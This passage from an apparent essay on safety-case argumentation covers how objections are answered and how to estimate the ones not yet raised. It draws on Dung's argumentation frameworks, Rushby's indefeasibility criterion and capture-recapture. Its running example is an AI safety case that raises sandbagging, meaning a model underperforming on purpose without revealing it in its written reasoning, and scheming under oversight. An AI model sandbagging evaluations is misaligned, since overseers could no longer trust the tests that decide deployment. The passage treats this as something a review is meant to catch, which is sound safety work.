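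The best evidence on how engineers use objections comes from *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024), an interview study of 19 people who had worked on real cases in industries such as cars, aviation, defence and rail. All 19 had used some form of review to gain confidence in a case, and 12 (63%) had used defeaters. The researchers recruited from their own professional networks, so the 63% may not be typical of the field.

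One participant's company had already produced a safety case for each release of its product. When it first searched systematically for doubts, it found about 25 problems it had missed. It could fix some immediately, but about 12 had no easy fix. This is a single account, with no comparison to show whether another careful review would have found as many. Still, it suggests that a company can complete a series of safety cases and miss serious problems if nobody sets out to attack the cases.

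The participants also said that the search for objections has no clear stopping point, whereas some other safety analyses have rules for when the work is complete. They added that engineers can often reword an ordinary claim as an objection with a reply, which can make a case look more thoroughly challenged than it was. They disagreed about whether to leave resolved objections in the finished case. Some thought keeping them added confidence, while others feared that readers who did not know the method would criticise the case unfairly.

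People also disagree about how much a resolved objection should count. Some think resolving it only returns the argument to where it stood before anyone objected, while others think the developer deserves some credit for finding and dealing with the problem. Diemert and colleagues report both views without choosing between them. The credit should probably depend on how demanding the search for problems was. Answering an objection that everyone expected to fail adds little, but a search that could well have exposed a fatal problem, and didn't, is evidence that the argument is sound.

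AI can help find objections. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports two tests of a tool that uses a language model to suggest them. Three reviewers assessed 171 of its suggestions, and eight practitioners used the tool while working on safety cases. The practitioners added about 32% of the suggestions to their cases. About 52% of the generated objections were specific about what was wrong, where and why, and about 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. People and the model each found objections the other missed, with about 23% coming only from people and about 30% only from the model. These results do not show that the practitioners could answer the objections they added.

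### Dung's test for whether a claim survives

A reply can attract objections of its own, and after a few rounds it becomes hard to see whether the original claim survives. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a formal method for working this out, called abstract argumentation. It uses only a list of arguments and a record of which ones attack which, and ignores what the arguments are about.

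A set of arguments is conflict-free if none of its members attacks another member or itself. The set defends an argument if, whenever something attacks that argument, a member of the set attacks the attacker. A conflict-free set that defends all its own members is admissible, which means roughly that a reasonable person could hold all of it at once. Dung uses the word "extension" for a set of arguments that can be accepted together, and two kinds matter here:

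- The **grounded extension** contains only what the attacks force us to accept. Start with the arguments that nothing attacks, add every argument that the set now defends, and repeat until there is nothing to add.
- A **preferred extension** is an admissible set that cannot be made any larger without ceasing to be admissible. There may be several, each representing a different defensible position.

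Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S. An argument outside an extension is rejected if a member of the extension attacks it, and undecided otherwise.

To see how this works, let C be the claim that Gemini lacks top human-level stealth, together with the test results that support it. Two objections, O1 and O2, attack it. The replies R1 and R2 are invented:

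- **O1:** The human comparison scores are too few and noisy.
- **R1:** A larger study found the same gap.
- **O2:** The model may have underperformed on purpose.
- **R2:** The model's written reasoning during the tests shows no sign of this.
- **O3:** A model can underperform on purpose without writing its plan down.

```
R1 --> O1 --> C <-- O2 <-- R2 <-- O3
```

A table of objections to C would have two rows, each with a reply. O3 might not appear at all, because it challenges a reply and not the claim. The grounded extension takes two rounds to build:

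1. Nothing attacks R1 or O3, so both are in. R1 attacks O1 and O3 attacks R2, so O1 and R2 are rejected.
2. The only argument that attacks O2 is R2, and O3 attacks R2. The set therefore defends O2, which is now in.

O2 attacks C, so C is rejected. The grounded extension is {R1, O3, O2}, which is also the only preferred extension. Both listed objections have a reply, but C is still rejected because one of those replies is itself defeated.

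Now suppose the developer adds evidence to R2 that the model's written reasoning reliably reveals any plan to underperform. R2 and O3 now contradict each other, so each attacks the other. R1 is the only argument that nothing attacks, and it defends C against O1 but not O2. The grounded extension is therefore just {R1}, and C is undecided. There are two preferred extensions. In {R1, R2, C}, R2 defeats O3 and C is accepted. In {R1, O3, O2}, O3 defeats R2 and C is rejected.

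The claim is defensible, as a developer might argue by pointing to {R1, R2, C}, but rejecting it is also defensible. Since the burden of proof is on the developer, a reviewer should use the grounded extension and treat an undecided claim as not established.

Assurance 2.0 gives a similar result for a different reason. Dung's method accepts O3 because nothing attacks it, and so rejects C. Bloomfield and colleagues would treat O3 as a doubt that nobody has investigated, which leaves R2, O2 and C all unsupported. They aim to identify the contested parts of a case, not to decide who is right about them. Under both methods, the developer cannot rely on C until someone deals with O3.

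### The limits of Dung's test

The result depends entirely on which attacks someone has listed. The table shows how small changes to the example affect the claim.

| Version of the example | Grounded extension | Result for C |
|---|---|---|
| As first drawn | {R1, O3, O2} | Rejected |
| R2 also attacks O3 | {R1} | Undecided |
| Nobody lists O3 | {R1, R2, C} | Accepted |
| The developer accepts O2 as a residual doubt, so it no longer attacks C | {R1, O3, O2, C} | Accepted |

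If nobody thinks of O3, the claim passes, although nothing about the model has changed. In the last row, the developer accepts a residual doubt. O2 is still in the extension, so the model may well have underperformed on purpose, but the developer has decided that this no longer counts against C. Dung's method cannot check whether that decision was justified. Here it would be hard to justify, because deliberate underperformance would remove most of the reason for believing C.

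The method also does not account for how strong an attack is. R1 defeats O1 whether the larger study tested 500 people or five. A groundless objection defeats a claim until someone replies, and even a weak reply restores the claim. When R2 and O3 attack each other, the claim stays undecided even if nearly all the evidence favours one side. Safety engineers' methods often have the same weakness. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes the effect of qualitative defeaters as binary, meaning that they either refute their target or leave it unchanged.

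Later versions of Dung's framework let users rank arguments or give attacks a weight. A reviewer can then record that R2 has much better evidence than O3, but still has to examine the evidence to judge that.

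## Which objections must be answered before a case can stand

Critics can always raise another objection to a safety case, including to its replies to earlier objections. A developer who had to answer them all would never finish, but one who could choose freely might answer only the easy ones. Philosophers of argument have debated since the 1990s how far the duty to answer objections extends, and safety engineers have proposed a stricter standard.

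### Johnson's dialectical tier

The philosopher Ralph Johnson holds that an argument needs more than premises and a conclusion, which he calls its illative core. It also needs a dialectical tier, in which the arguer replies to objections and deals with rival positions. Aikin (2018), in *Why the Dialectical Tier is an Epistemic Animal*, reduces Johnson's reasoning to two premises and a conclusion:

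```
1. Every argument must be manifestly rational.
2. No argument is manifestly rational without a dialectical tier.
3. Therefore every argument must have a dialectical tier.
```

An argument is manifestly rational if it is reasonable and the people it addresses can see that it is. Johnson holds that arguments should be manifestly rational because their purpose is to persuade people with reasons. An argument that leaves an objection unanswered is not manifestly rational, because people who hold the objection cannot see that they ought to accept the conclusion, even if the objection is mistaken.

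Critics have attacked both premises. Some say that a good argument has to be rational but doesn't have to look rational to everyone. Others say that replies to weak objections make the reasoning harder to follow, and that it is irrational to answer criticism one knows to be misguided. Aikin responds that a speaker who knows a subject well may be right that a familiar worry is groundless, but a listener who doesn't know the subject well has no reason to dismiss the worry until someone explains why. A reviewer of a safety case is usually in the listener's position. The developer may have excellent reasons for ignoring an objection, but the reviewer can't assess them unless they are written down.

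Johnson (2002), in *The Dialectical Tier Revisited*, sets three conditions for an adequate dialectical tier, the part of an argument that answers objections, and illustrates them with John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill argues that a government that silences an opinion assumes its own infallibility. He considers the objection that silencing an opinion assumes no more infallibility than anything else a government does on its own judgement, and replies that it assumes much more. Mill could have failed by misstating the objection, answering it badly, or leaving out another objection that he should have answered. Johnson thinks the ordinary standards for arguments can settle whether a reply is good, but admits that "we are in uncharted territory" on which objections an arguer must include.

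### The regress and the ways out of it

The philosopher Trudy Govier pointed out that Johnson's requirement seems to have no end. A reply to an objection is itself an argument, so if every argument needs a dialectical tier, the reply needs one too, and so do the replies in that tier. An arguer would therefore need infinitely many arguments to support one conclusion.

Johnson answered that he meant the requirement only for the best examples of argument. But as his colleague Hans Hansen noted, the regress returns for any argument that does need a tier, and Johnson did not answer that point. Johnson also observed that premises raise the same problem, since each could need a further premise to support it, yet nobody concludes that arguing is impossible.

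Aikin develops this comparison using three traditional responses to the regress of reasons. The first is that some reasons, such as direct experience, need no supporting argument. The second is that a body of beliefs can support itself by fitting together well. The third is that every finite argument is incomplete, and people stop for practical reasons, ready to resume if someone raises a new question. The third suits safety cases best, because a developer has to decide by some date whether to deploy a system. The developer can state when the case expires and what would reopen it.

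Jonathan Adler (2004), in *Shedding Dialectical Tiers*, rejects any duty to answer objections, arguing that it demands too much of arguers and would harm the practice of arguing. On this view, an arguer who has good reason to think an objection fails may dismiss it without explaining why. Objections still matter, but a community of arguers can deal with them better than each arguer can alone. This is plausible for published research, where critics have years to respond, but much less plausible for a system that a company will deploy next month on the basis of a document few outsiders have seen. In that case, the community may find a mistake only after it has caused harm.

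Govier (1997), in *Arguing Forever?*, keeps the duty to answer objections but limits it. She distinguishes an Exhaustive Case, which deals with every objection raised up to a given time, from a Good Case, which deals only with the significant ones. An objection is significant if it would refute the position or show the argument to be worthless, or if the audience takes it seriously. The arguer should therefore answer even an objection that seems silly if it worries the audience. Govier considers judging significance by logic alone but rejects this because arguers would then be judging the objections to their own arguments and might favour themselves.

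In *More on Arguers and Their Dialectical Obligations* (2001), Johnson proposed that an arguer should respond to all objections if possible, and otherwise prioritise those most able to undermine the argument. In *Anticipating Objections as a Way of Coping With Dissensus* (2007), he named three factors to weigh: an objection's strength, its closeness to the arguer's position, and its salience, or prominence in the debate. He also criticised Govier's simpler rule that an arguer should find and answer one rival position, one objection to the conclusion and one to the argument. That rule ignores the strength of objections, and Johnson saw no reason to require one objection instead of two.

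For a safety case, an objection's strength should matter much more than its salience. DeepMind's list omits the premise that severe harm requires situational awareness. If that premise is false, the tests of situational awareness lose their relevance and the case depends on the stealth tests alone. If a safety case had to answer only the objections that someone had raised, DeepMind could have ignored this problem until a critic mentioned it.

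Waiting for critics is also risky because people are often bad at criticising their own views. Govier cites interviews by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn with 160 people about topics such as the causes of unemployment, in which half could not state an objection to their own position. Kuhn's subjects were members of the public, and graduate students in philosophy did very well, so the figure doesn't transfer directly to safety engineers. But it is a good reason to give the writers of a safety case a set of questions to work through.

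### Critical questions

The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton compiled such questions for many common types of argument. Each type has a scheme, which sets out its usual premises and conclusion, and a list of critical questions about its usual weak points. Reviewers who recognise an argument's type can start from the list even if nobody has objected yet.

One common type is the argument from expert opinion: an expert says something, so it is probably true. *Expert Authority and Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) lists Walton's six questions, which run roughly as follows:

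1. **Expertise:** How credible is this person as an expert?
2. **Field:** Is the person an expert in the field the claim belongs to?
3. **Opinion:** What did the person say that implies the claim?
4. **Trustworthiness:** Is the person personally reliable?
5. **Consistency:** Does the claim agree with what other experts say?
6. **Backup evidence:** Does the person's statement rest on evidence?

DeepMind cites expert consensus for its premise about situational awareness, so all six questions apply. The third may be the most useful because DeepMind needs experts to say that severe harm is impossible without situational awareness, not only that situational awareness would help a scheming model. The fifth also matters because experts have not agreed how much situational awareness severe harm requires.

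Walton's *On a Razor's Edge* (2014) recommends questioning experts instead of only deciding whether to trust them. People have to rely on experts but tend to defer to them too much, and someone who wants to mislead can make any questioner look presumptuous. This is a particular danger with AI safety cases, because the developer often employs many of the people who know the system best.

Someone arguing from analogy infers that what holds in one case, the source, also holds in a similar case, the target. DeepMind's source case is a company's staff under ordinary oversight, where supposedly only exceptionally stealthy people could cause severe harm. Its target case is an AI system under similar oversight. The table applies the three critical questions that Walton (2014) gives in *Argumentation Schemes for Argument from Analogy*.

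| Critical question | Objection to the comparison with employees |
|---|---|
| Do the two cases differ in ways that weaken the similarity? | An AI system may act too fast for its overseers, have more chances to do harm, or write code that people cannot follow |
| Is the conclusion right in the source case? | The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 caused severe harm, although nobody at the company was acting stealthily |
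| Does another similar case support a different conclusion? | Knight Capital's faulty trading software had no stealth but still caused heavy losses |

All five of DeepMind's own objections to the comparison belong in the first row, with none in the other two. DeepMind could reply that both incidents were accidents, but only if it also narrowed its top-level claim to scheming.

A long list of similarities would not answer these objections unless the similarities were relevant. In a textbook example that Walton discusses, a buyer expects a car to use little fuel because a friend's car of the same make does. The cars' similar weight and body shape support the inference, but their white paint and tinted windows do not. Similarly, it helps DeepMind if reviewers check AI-written code as carefully as code from staff, but it doesn't help that both are in the same programming language.

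A reviewer who works through a list of critical questions may still miss a serious objection. Scholars have published several such lists, and *The Rule of Similarity and Defeasible Argumentation* notes that they all differ. Lumer argues in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes* that many of Walton's schemes are fallacious if the aim is to reach true beliefs, because Walton did not develop them systematically for that purpose. If Lumer is right, an argument could fit its scheme, survive every question on the list and still give little reason to believe its conclusion. The questions are useful for finding objections, but answering them all is poor evidence that a case is adequate.

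### The indefeasibility criterion

In *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2020) proposes a standard that also covers objections nobody has raised. Under this standard, a safety case should be indefeasible, meaning that no new information would make its readers withdraw their belief in it. Since nobody can check all possible information, Rushby adds a more realistic version, in which readers "cannot imagine any" such information.

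The idea comes from a debate about what knowledge is. Philosophers long defined knowledge as justified true belief, and an example from Bertrand Russell shows the problem with that definition. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but only because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and justified, but most people would say she doesn't know the time. Some philosophers therefore added that the justification must have no defeaters. Alice's has one, because she would no longer rely on the clock if she learned that it had stopped.

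A second example complicates the condition. We see Tom Grabit steal a library book. We don't know that his mother says he is away and his identical twin is in the library, or that she has dementia and there is no twin. Tom did steal the book. Her statement alone would defeat our belief, but her dementia defeats her statement. The condition therefore has to be that no defeater remains undefeated, which leads back to replies and replies to replies. Rushby leaves this puzzle to philosophers. Many of their examples concern poorly justified beliefs that happen to be true, and engineers should not rely on such beliefs.

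One objection is that only an omniscient person could know that no defeater remains. Rushby replies that engineers can turn much of this doubt into specific claims they can examine. For example, a critic may worry that the designers missed a hazard. The developer should then claim separately that the list of hazards is complete, and support that claim with evidence of how the designers searched, how diligently they did it, and how well the method has worked before. The critic can then examine that evidence instead of speculating about unknown hazards.

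Rushby also treats incomplete evidence differently from evidence with a basic flaw. Testing is always incomplete, and engineers can manage that by testing more or by adding another kind of evidence. But if they tested the wrong version of the software, the results are worthless however many tests they ran. Rushby calls incompleteness a graduated defeat, which developers must manage, and a basic flaw a noetic defeat, which they must eliminate. In the DeepMind case, the small number of human participants is a graduated problem. Sandbagging is closer to a noetic one, because more tests of the same kind would not reveal it.

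In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) respond to the charge of perfectionism by letting engineers deliberately accept residual doubts. A case is not indefeasible if there may be doubts the engineers don't know about, or known doubts they haven't consciously addressed.

This answers the complaint that the criterion demands certainty, but not the complaint that it depends on the team's imagination. There may always be doubts that nobody knows about, so on a literal reading no safety case is indefeasible. On the realistic reading, a team that thinks of few doubts can meet the standard more easily than a team that thinks of many. Evidence about the search for hazards helps, but it can also be wrong. Rushby himself cites the inappropriate hazard assessment behind the Fukushima nuclear accident. The criterion is most useful as an instruction to keep looking for defeaters. When a developer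 declares that a case has met it, a reviewer mainly learns that the people who looked could not think of any more.

### Whether an objector needs evidence

The developer has to show that the system is safe, but this does not settle what a critic must provide before the developer must answer a particular objection. The critic might need evidence that the objection is true, or it might be enough that the developer has not ruled it out.

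The best reason to require evidence for an objection is that bare possibilities are unlimited. Anyone can say that a model might have a hidden ability, whether the model is safe or dangerous. If that were enough to block a safety case, no case could succeed and reviewers would learn nothing from the failures. Johnson holds that an objection backed by reasons has a stronger claim to an answer than a mere assertion. Pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument, normally obliges people to defend a claim whenever someone challenges it. But even under this theory, they need not defend it again to the same challenger if nothing has changed, or defend it at all to someone who refuses to accept any rules or starting points.

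Rushby expects strict standards to reduce the number of nuisance objections. As a case nears completion, its record should already contain the reasons most of them fail, so the developer can dismiss them quickly. This works for repeated or careless objections but doesn't help with a new possibility that is hard to test.

On the other side, critics of an AI system often cannot get evidence, because the developer controls the model, the test records and the monitoring data. Requiring evidence from them would reward a developer for sharing less. The size of the possible harm matters as well. Let q be the probability that an objection is correct, and r the yearly probability of catastrophe if it is. The objection then adds a risk of about q × r. In the sketch of a safety case by Buhl and colleagues, the limit for a catastrophe is one in ten million per year. Suppose, with invented figures, that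 reviewers are 99.9% sure an objection is wrong, but that if it is right the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1%:

q × r = 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

That is one in a hundred thousand, a hundred times the limit. When the limit is this low, showing that an objection is probably wrong is not a sufficient reply. Requiring a critic to show that it is probably right would set a far higher standard than the decision requires.

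Nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably, which weakens the calculation. A critic could invent any disaster, assign it a chance of one in a hundred thousand and demand an answer. Holding a system back can also cause harm, so critics could invent unlikely disasters that would result from holding it back too.

Walton's work on expert opinion suggests a compromise. It divides critical questions into assumptions and exceptions. The arguer has to support an assumption when someone questions it, but a critic who alleges an exception has to give a reason for thinking it applies. For example, if a critic asks what evidence an expert had, the arguer must produce it, but a critic who suggests that the expert is dishonest must say why.

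Pollock's two kinds of defeater suggest a similar division for objections to safety cases. A critic who claims that Gemini does have top human-level stealth is making a rebutting objection and should offer evidence. A critic who raises sandbagging is making an undercutting objection, and should only have to explain how a capable model could have produced the same low scores and why the tests would not have revealed it, without showing that Gemini underperformed on purpose. Because the developer relies on those scores, it should then have to show that they reflect Gemini's actual ability.

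Under this rule, the critic has to describe a specific way the argument could fail that is consistent with the known facts. The worse the possible harm, the lower the probability of failure at which the developer must investigate. A critic who says only that the model might have an ability nobody has thought of has not met this condition, and no test could settle that claim. But the critic can ask what supports the developer's claim to have considered every relevant ability, and the developer should be able to answer.

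## Estimating the objections nobody has listed

A developer who claims to have considered every relevant objection needs better evidence than the length of its list. Fifty objections could be nearly all there are, or a small fraction. The count also depends on how the writer divides them. DeepMind's list has five rows on the comparison between AI systems and employees, which another writer could have merged into one or split into ten. Comparing lists from people who searched separately is more informative. If they keep finding the same objections, there may be few left to find, but if their lists are mostly different, there are probably many more.

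### Capture-recapture

Biologists use this idea to count animals. They catch some deer, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about half the population. Software engineers have used the same method, called capture-recapture, since the 1970s to estimate how many defects they have missed.

Suppose two teams search the same safety case for objections without any contact. Team A lists a objections, team B lists b, and m objections are on both lists. Then:

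estimated total = (a × b) / m

Suppose team A lists 20 objections and team B lists 15, with 10 in common. Team A found 10 of team B's 15, or two thirds. If team A also found two thirds of all objections, the total is 30. If the teams have only 4 in common, team A found 4 of team B's 15, or about 27%, and the same assumption gives a total of 75.

| | 10 in common | 4 in common |
|---|---|---|
| Found by team A only | 10 | 16 |
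| Found by team B only | 5 | 11 |
| Different objections found | 25 | 31 |
| Estimated total | 30 | 75 |
| Estimated number missing | 5 | 44 |
| Estimated share found | 83% | 41% |

The longer combined list is less complete. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) derives the number missing directly. If the searches are independent, it is the number only A found times the number only B found, divided by the number both found. That gives 10 × 5 / 10 = 5 missing from the shorter list and 16 × 11 / 4 = 44 missing from the longer one.

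A small overlap makes the estimate unstable. With 5 objections in common the total would be 60, and with 3 it would be 100, so one decision about whether two differently worded objections are the same can change the estimate a lot. With none in common, the formula divides by zero. The statistician Douglas Chapman devised a version for small samples, (a + 1)(b + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives about 66 instead of 75 and leaves the smaller estimate at about 30.

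### Reviewers who think alike

The formula assumes that all objections are equally easy to find, and that a team is equally likely to find an objection whether or not the other team found it. Suppose instead that a safety case has 100 objections. Thirty are obvious to machine learning researchers, and the other 70 require experience in other fields, such as accident investigation or company management. Two teams of machine learning researchers search the case and find only obvious objections. Team A finds 20 of the 30, team B finds 15, and by chance they have about 10 in common.

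These are the same figures as in the reassuring example, so the teams would estimate a total of 30 objections and believe they had found 83% of them, when they had really found 25%. They could not detect the error from their figures. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, found the same problem when applying capture-recapture to incomplete computer logs, where the estimates could be badly wrong with no sign of it in the output. Adding a third team of machine learning researchers would only make the wrong estimate look more certain.

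Teams that talk to each other, or that read the developer's list before they start, also inflate the overlap. If the teams instead divide the work, with one examining the tests and the other the oversight arrangements, they will find few of the same objections even if each is thorough, and the estimate will be too high.

### Tests on documents with known defects

Nobody knows how many objections a real safety case has, so researchers have tested capture-recapture on documents whose defects they already knew. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used data from professionals at a NASA centre who had searched eight software requirements documents. Each document contained 15 to 29 defects and had been read by six to eight people. The researchers formed every possible team of two to six readers and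 compared each team's estimate with the true number of defects.

Most of the estimates were too low. The researchers considered a typical error of more than 20% too large to be useful, and no version of the method met that standard with fewer than four readers. With three readers, the best version's estimate was typically 27% too low. With four or more, the versions that allow for some defects being harder to find did best, though a few of them occasionally produced enormous overestimates. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995) also reports underestimates, and attributes them to assumptions that do not fully hold in software development.

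El-Emam and Laitenberger were more positive about teams of two, because they asked whether an estimate leads to the right decision about inspecting a document again. They simulated a document with 30 defects under 48 combinations of reader skill and defect difficulty. Decisions based on Chapman's version were better than the usual practice of never inspecting again. In one of their examples, readers find 20 of the 30 defects, and the company's standard is to find at least 57%. An estimate of 24 defects is 20% too low, but the readers meet the standard whether the total is 24 or 30.

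The same error can also cause a wrong decision. If the readers had found only 14 of the 30 defects (47%), an estimate of 24 would put the share found at 58%, and the document would pass. The simulated readers also searched independently, which real colleagues may not do. When the estimates are wrong, they are mostly too low, so a small overlap between separate searches is a good reason to keep looking, but a large overlap is only a weak reason to stop.

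### Two hazard analyses of one clinic

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) tested whether different groups using a systematic method find the same hazards. They ran two workshops at a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The workshops took place on the same day with the same facilitators, and each had five participants: three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer.

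One group used the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), in which facilitators go through a process and ask what would happen if each step went wrong. The other used Healthcare Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (HFMEA), in which participants list the ways each step could fail and rate each failure's likelihood and severity. The SWIFT workshop took two hours and the HFMEA workshop took six. Two researchers then compared the lists:

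| Method | Risks found | Fully matched on the other list | Partly matched | Not matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | 61 | 17 | 11 | 33 |
| HFMEA | 72 | 16 | 14 | 42 |

The two counts of full matches differ by one because a single risk on one list sometimes corresponded to two on the other. More than half the risks on each list had no match at all. The lists also differed on serious risks. The HFMEA group gave the highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to analyse further, and none of those 12 had a full match on the SWIFT list.

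Potts and colleagues applied capture-recapture to the lists, counting each partial match as half a match, and estimated that there were about 190 risks in all, of which the two workshops together had found about 110. But the estimate depends heavily on what counts as a match. With Chapman's formula, counting only full matches raises it to about 258, and counting partial matches as full ones lowers it to about 150. The two researchers had agreed only moderately on the matches before discussing them.

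Even the highest of these figures probably leaves out an important group of risks. Earlier investigations of the service had identified poor communication with other health services, especially family doctors, as a major problem, but both workshops largely missed it. Both had worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks, which covered only what the clinic controlled. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the staff took blood samples. The HFMEA group asked whether patients understood their treatment, but set the question aside because it did not fit the structure of the exercise.

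The participants had little sense of what they had missed. Nine of the ten thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards. The study was small, and the difference in length may explain some of the difference between the lists. However, Potts and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which two groups used the same method on the same process and identified only a few of the same risks.

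Most organisations never make such a comparison. In *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 of the 62 studies covered had used only one method. Safety engineers sometimes do even less. Gohar and colleagues note in their taxonomy that some organisations do only one round of searching for defeaters, which leaves no overlap between searches to measure.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that AI developers should adopt systematic hazard analysis too, because without it a safety case cannot give high assurance that its writers have found every significant risk. STPA, or Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, covers human and organisational causes of accidents as well as technical ones. In a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that, if known earlier, would probably have let them prevent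 at least four major incidents. That is a good reason to use the method. But both groups at the clinic also used systematic methods, and both still left a major problem off their lists because it fell outside a boundary someone had drawn beforehand.

### The chance that the next objection is new

Capture-recapture with two teams needs two complete lists. If objections arrive one at a time from many people, a developer can use an estimate that the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. It gives the probability that the next report will contain an objection nobody has raised before:

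chance of a new objection ≈ objections raised exactly once / total number of reports

Suppose reviewers have sent in 40 reports, each containing one objection, and 12 of the objections appear only once. The estimated chance that the next report will contain a new objection is 12/40, or 30%. Any of the 40 reports could have arrived last, and its objection would have been new only if no other report contained it, which is true of 12 of the 40.

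The Good-Turing estimate does not measure how many objections are missing. A 30% chance could mean three unlisted objections, each with a 10% chance of coming up next, or 300, each with a 0.1% chance. The estimate also assumes that the next report will come from the same kind of source as the earlier ones. If the first 40 came from machine learning researchers and the next comes from a railway safety inspector, the chance of a new objection may be much higher.

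Developers can easily lose the data they need for this estimate. If they delete duplicates to keep the list tidy, nobody can tell how many times each objection came up. The Defeater Cards that Gohar and colleagues propose have space for who found an objection, their expertise and the method they used. To estimate what is missing, the developer would also have to record everyone who later found the same objection independently.

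### Planted flaws

Another way to test a search is to plant some flaws and see how many the reviewers find. Harlan Mills proposed this method, called error seeding, for software in 1972. Suppose someone plants 10 flaws in a copy of a safety case, and the reviewers find 6 of them along with 30 real ones. If they find real flaws at the same 60% rate, there are about 30/0.6 = 50 real flaws, and they have missed about 20.

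Ten planted flaws are too few for a precise estimate. A reviewer whose true success rate was anywhere from about 26% to 88% could plausibly find 6 of the 10, so there could be anywhere from about 34 to 115 real flaws.

Error seeding has an advantage over the other methods because someone knows the right answer for the planted flaws. It works with a single team and can expose reviewers who barely read the document. Its weakness is that it assumes planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. Briand and colleagues cite John Musa and colleagues' view that planted software defects are much easier to find. If reviewers in the example found only 30% of the real flaws, there would be 100 real flaws, twice the estimate.

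Someone seeding errors in a safety case can easily change a sample size or attach the wrong test report to a claim. Planting a flaw like the missing objection to DeepMind's premise about situational awareness is much harder, because that premise may look reasonable until someone asks what would happen if it were false. They can also plant only the kinds of flaws they already know about. Error seeding therefore measures how well reviewers find familiar mistakes, but provides little evidence of how likely they are to find unfamiliar ones.

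### Why AI safety cases strain the assumptions

All these methods require deciding whether two people have raised the same objection. This is already difficult with software defects. In the data that Briand and colleagues used, readers sometimes located the same defect in different places and described it differently, so two people had to merge the lists. Objections to an argument are even harder to count. One row in DeepMind's list covers a model that underperforms on purpose, a model that recognises the test, and a model that lacked better supporting software. Another team could reasonably list these as three objections, which would change the overlap between lists.

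The set of objections also has to stay the same during the search. Briand and colleagues thought this a safe assumption for software inspections, because everyone reads the same document. A developer who revises a safety case between reviews removes some objections and creates others, since new replies can also be open to objection. Two teams' lists can be compared only if both teams reviewed the same version of the case, for the same version of the model.

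Independence is probably the hardest condition to meet. Many of the people qualified to review an AI safety case know the same research and worry about the same few scenarios, and they usually see only what the developer shows them. If the developer leaves out how it controls changes to a model, several outside teams may all miss the omission, just as both workshops at the clinic missed what was outside their diagram. In their paper on confidence in AI safety cases, Barrett and colleagues consider blind spots inevitable when developers assess their own systems, and recommend using challengers from inside and outside the company. The overlap would mean more if the reviewers had different training and access, though they might still share some blind spots.

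Finally, the methods count objections without considering how serious each one is. Even if reviewers have found an estimated 95% of the objections, one of the missing 5% could defeat the whole argument. Reviewers could make a separate estimate for serious objections, but it would be less reliable because it would be based on far fewer objections.

### Language models as generators of objections

Language models can suggest objections far faster than people can. The 171 suggestions in Viger's tests of such a tool concerned two real safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. One objection to the collider's safety case was that it relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous loss of the particle beam. This is useful because engineers then know which system they need evidence about.

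Few of the suggestions were useless, but people do not agree well on which ones are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, compared the scores that two safety experts had given them. The experts had scored each suggestion from 0 to 2 on whether it explained what was wrong, where and why. Rohlinger and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

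κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The highest kappa was 0.44 and the lowest was −0.02, for whether the suggestions about the cruise control explained why something was wrong. On that question, the experts agreed on 42 of 75 suggestions, or 56%, when chance alone would have produced about 57%. One expert gave the top score to 55 suggestions and the other to 50, but they often gave it to different ones. The overall share of good suggestions may therefore be more reliable than a verdict on any particular suggestion. A developer who lets one engineer discard the poor suggestions may lose objections that another engineer would have kept.

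In Viger's user study, practitioners alone found 23% of the objections, the model alone found 30%, and both presumably found the other 47%. From these figures, capture-recapture roughly estimates that both missed 23 × 30 / 47, or about 15 objections for every 100 on the combined list. This is probably too low, because the practitioners were working with the tool, so the searches were not independent, and objections that were hard for both would not appear in the figures.

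Language models also tend to stop too early. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested models on files with a known number of security flaws. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, found 94% of the flaws in C programs when each file had one flaw, but only 46% when each had nine. It missed flaws but rarely reported false ones. Newer models may do better, but the result shows how error seeding can mislead. A developer who tested this model on files with one planted flaw each would conclude that it misses very little, and would greatly overestimate the share it finds in a file with many.

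The choice of model matters too. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), researchers used models from five vendors to carry out STPA on the same three hardware systems, and the thoroughness of the results varied more than threefold. They also had their tool analyse itself. It listed 15 hazards and 156 ways a control action could be unsafe, and linked each of the 156 to a hazard and to a rule for preventing it. The software creates these links automatically, so they don't show that the list of hazards is complete. Every entry would still be linked if the tool had missed a sixteenth hazard.

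Because models are cheap to run, a developer could ask one for objections hundreds of times and use the Good-Turing estimate to see when new ones become rare. But this would only show that the model was unlikely to produce many new objections from the same instructions and documents. Many others could remain, since repeated runs of one model are more like repeated interviews with one reviewer than like separate searches. Models from different vendors may be somewhat more independent, but they have learned from much of the same published text. It would be better to compare a model's list with one from people who had not seen it, especially people with unwritten knowledge of the system.

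## How much confidence the replies and leftover doubts allow

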